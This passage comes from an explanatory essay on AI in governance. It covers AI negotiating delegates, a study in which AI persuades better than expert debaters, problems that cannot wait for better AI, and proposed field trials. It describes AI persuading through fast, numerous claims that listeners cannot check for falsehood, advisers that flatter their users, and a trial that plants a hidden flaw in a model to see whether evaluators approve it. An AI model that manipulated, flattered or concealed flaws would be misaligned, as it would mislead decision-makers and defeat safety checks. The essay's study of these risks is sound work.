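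They also suggest that two rivals could let their AI delegates exchange confidential information, report only the final agreement and forget everything else. Other AI systems could enforce a treaty, for instance by restricting what each side's automated army can do. If this worked, it would ease the commitment problem as well as the difficulty of negotiating.

These proposals have been argued for but not tested, and several obstacles would remain even if negotiating were easy. A household could pretend not to mind the noise and let its neighbours pay for quiet. The result also depends on who starts with the legal right. If the data centre has the right to make noise, the residents have to pay it to stop, and the poorest may have nothing to offer. Workers who have already lost their bargaining power to automation would be in the same position, however good their delegates were.

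Rival governments would also have to trust the delegates with their secrets, which is unlikely if one side built them. And while having machines enforce a treaty makes its promises more credible, it could also lock both sides into a treaty they have come to regret.

### AI that persuades better than experts

People who take advice from AI need to be able to reject bad advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they can. In four experiments, 6,923 listeners had almost 19,000 text conversations with either a human persuader or an AI system, without being told which. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, and listeners rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

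| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

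The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. A difference in speed between AI and people can therefore matter even within a 14-minute conversation.

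Making more claims was associated with more persuasion, whether or not the claims were true. Listeners were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much listeners thought the persuader had made things up.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared too. This is reassuring about elections that are months away, but less so about quick decisions, such as when a minister reads AI advice and signs an order the same day.

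The experiments have limits. The listeners were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and someone who meets a trusted colleague in person might be harder to sway. The AI also had instructions to persuade, whereas a good adviser would set out both sides. But the person taking the advice may not be able to see the adviser's instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models argue for.

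MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people who know AI can argue for anything will become stubborn and ignore good advice. They note that politicians already choose advisers partly for loyalty, and an AI system that flatters its user would suit them.

One possible protection is to make AI advisers slower and briefer, and to have someone else check their sources before a decision. This would give up some of the speed that made the advisers attractive. Full speed may be worth the risk for routine decisions that officials can easily reverse, but probably not for a decision to launch weapons or change a constitution.

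### Which problems can wait for better AI?

Later AI systems should be better, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, that only some problems can be left for those systems to solve. The case for treating all preparation except work on alignment as wasted effort is that people could ask an aligned superintelligent AI to solve their other problems, and if the AI isn't aligned, those problems will hardly matter.

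| Task | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | Later AI would quickly overtake the early work |
| Deciding who may settle other star systems | Yes, if nobody launches first | A temporary ban on launches would leave time to use better AI |
| Preventing a coup that uses AI | No | AI could be good enough for a coup before it is good enough to prevent one |
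| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Governments are setting precedents now |
| Teaching officials about AI | No | People would still need time to learn |
| A US–China promise to share power | No | The winner of a race would have no reason to agree |

AI persuasion is an example of a problem that arrives before the AI tools that would help people handle it. AI systems can already out-argue experts in text, but the public doesn't trust any AI system to judge which arguments are honest.

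An agreement to share power depends on uncertainty about who will win. A government with a 20% chance of winning everything might swap it for a guaranteed 20% share, because the first fifth of the world's resources is worth far more to it than the last. Once it has won, it would be giving up resources for nothing in return. If AI arrived after the race and drafted a perfect treaty, the winner might still refuse to sign. An earlier promise would help only if the loser could still enforce it.

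People can also make AI useful for a particular problem sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest collecting the right data in advance and giving officials secure systems that procurement rules allow them to use. They think gaining even a few months could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. Their advice is sensible even for someone who expects slower change, since a government department may take years to buy software that companies already have.

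### What faster analysis can't supply

Human attention would remain scarce even if every AI system were honest. Chen and colleagues had their agents write a short paper on each of the 1,601 methods so that people could check them. At 20 minutes per paper, one person would need more than 13 working weeks to read them all. Another AI system could summarise the papers, but the reader would have to trust the summary. Similarly, in *Habermolt*, a delegate that joins more debates leaves its user with more past statements to correct by hand.

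Accurate analysis doesn't make a decision legitimate. Even if an AI system could predict exactly how a country would vote, the losing side would have good reason to demand an election. People often accept a decision they dislike because they took part in it and can try to reverse it later. Laukkonen and colleagues' objection to paternalistic AI also applies to AI delegates, unless users know roughly what their delegates are doing and can stop them. Low and colleagues warn that inaccurate delegates could distort a decision while making it look as if many people had taken part.

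People who delegate also lose one of the main benefits of deliberation, which is hearing the other side and sometimes changing their minds. A user who missed the debate may be surprised by a compromise the delegate accepted after 50 rounds of discussion.

Some parties don't want an agreement. The mill owners who resisted limits on child labour did not need better analysis of the factory laws. AI would have helped reformers write those laws, but it would also have helped the owners find loopholes and send Parliament thousands of objections. A broker can help find a deal that benefits every side, but when one side gains from delay, the others need a vote, a court or some other way to overrule it.

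### Trials that would measure the lag

The experiments so far measured whether people liked a statement, changed their minds or improved a test score. None measured how long a real problem went on doing harm. Several trials could come closer:

- **Noticing problems.** A health service could randomly choose half of its hospitals and have AI review their safety reports as they arrive. Researchers would count the days until staff confirmed a real fault, and the false alarms along the way. They would need new reports, because a model may already have learned from later news which old problems turned out to be serious.
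- **Deciding on AI advice.** Officials could face a simulated emergency with no AI, with a normal AI adviser or with one limited to short, slow replies. Researchers would plant errors in some of the advice. If AI cut the decision from ten days to two but officials accepted most of the errors, the tool would have failed.
- **Judging whether a model is safe.** One team could secretly build a flaw into a model, and other teams could assess it with or without automated researchers. The most important result would be how often each team confidently approved the flawed model, which is the failure that Bowkis and colleagues fear.
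- **Settling disputes.** Towns could randomly receive AI mediators and delegates for local conflicts, including some in which one side benefits from delay. Researchers would record the time from the first complaint to a working solution, and check a year later whether the losers still accepted it.

The last trial would be the most realistic and the slowest. If disputes took 24 months on average, with a standard deviation of 12, researchers would need about 63 towns in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a six-month improvement. They would also need more than two years, and by then the AI systems they had tested would be obsolete. Researchers would do better to start with disputes that towns usually settle within a few weeks, such as noise complaints, and to repeat the trial with each new generation of AI.
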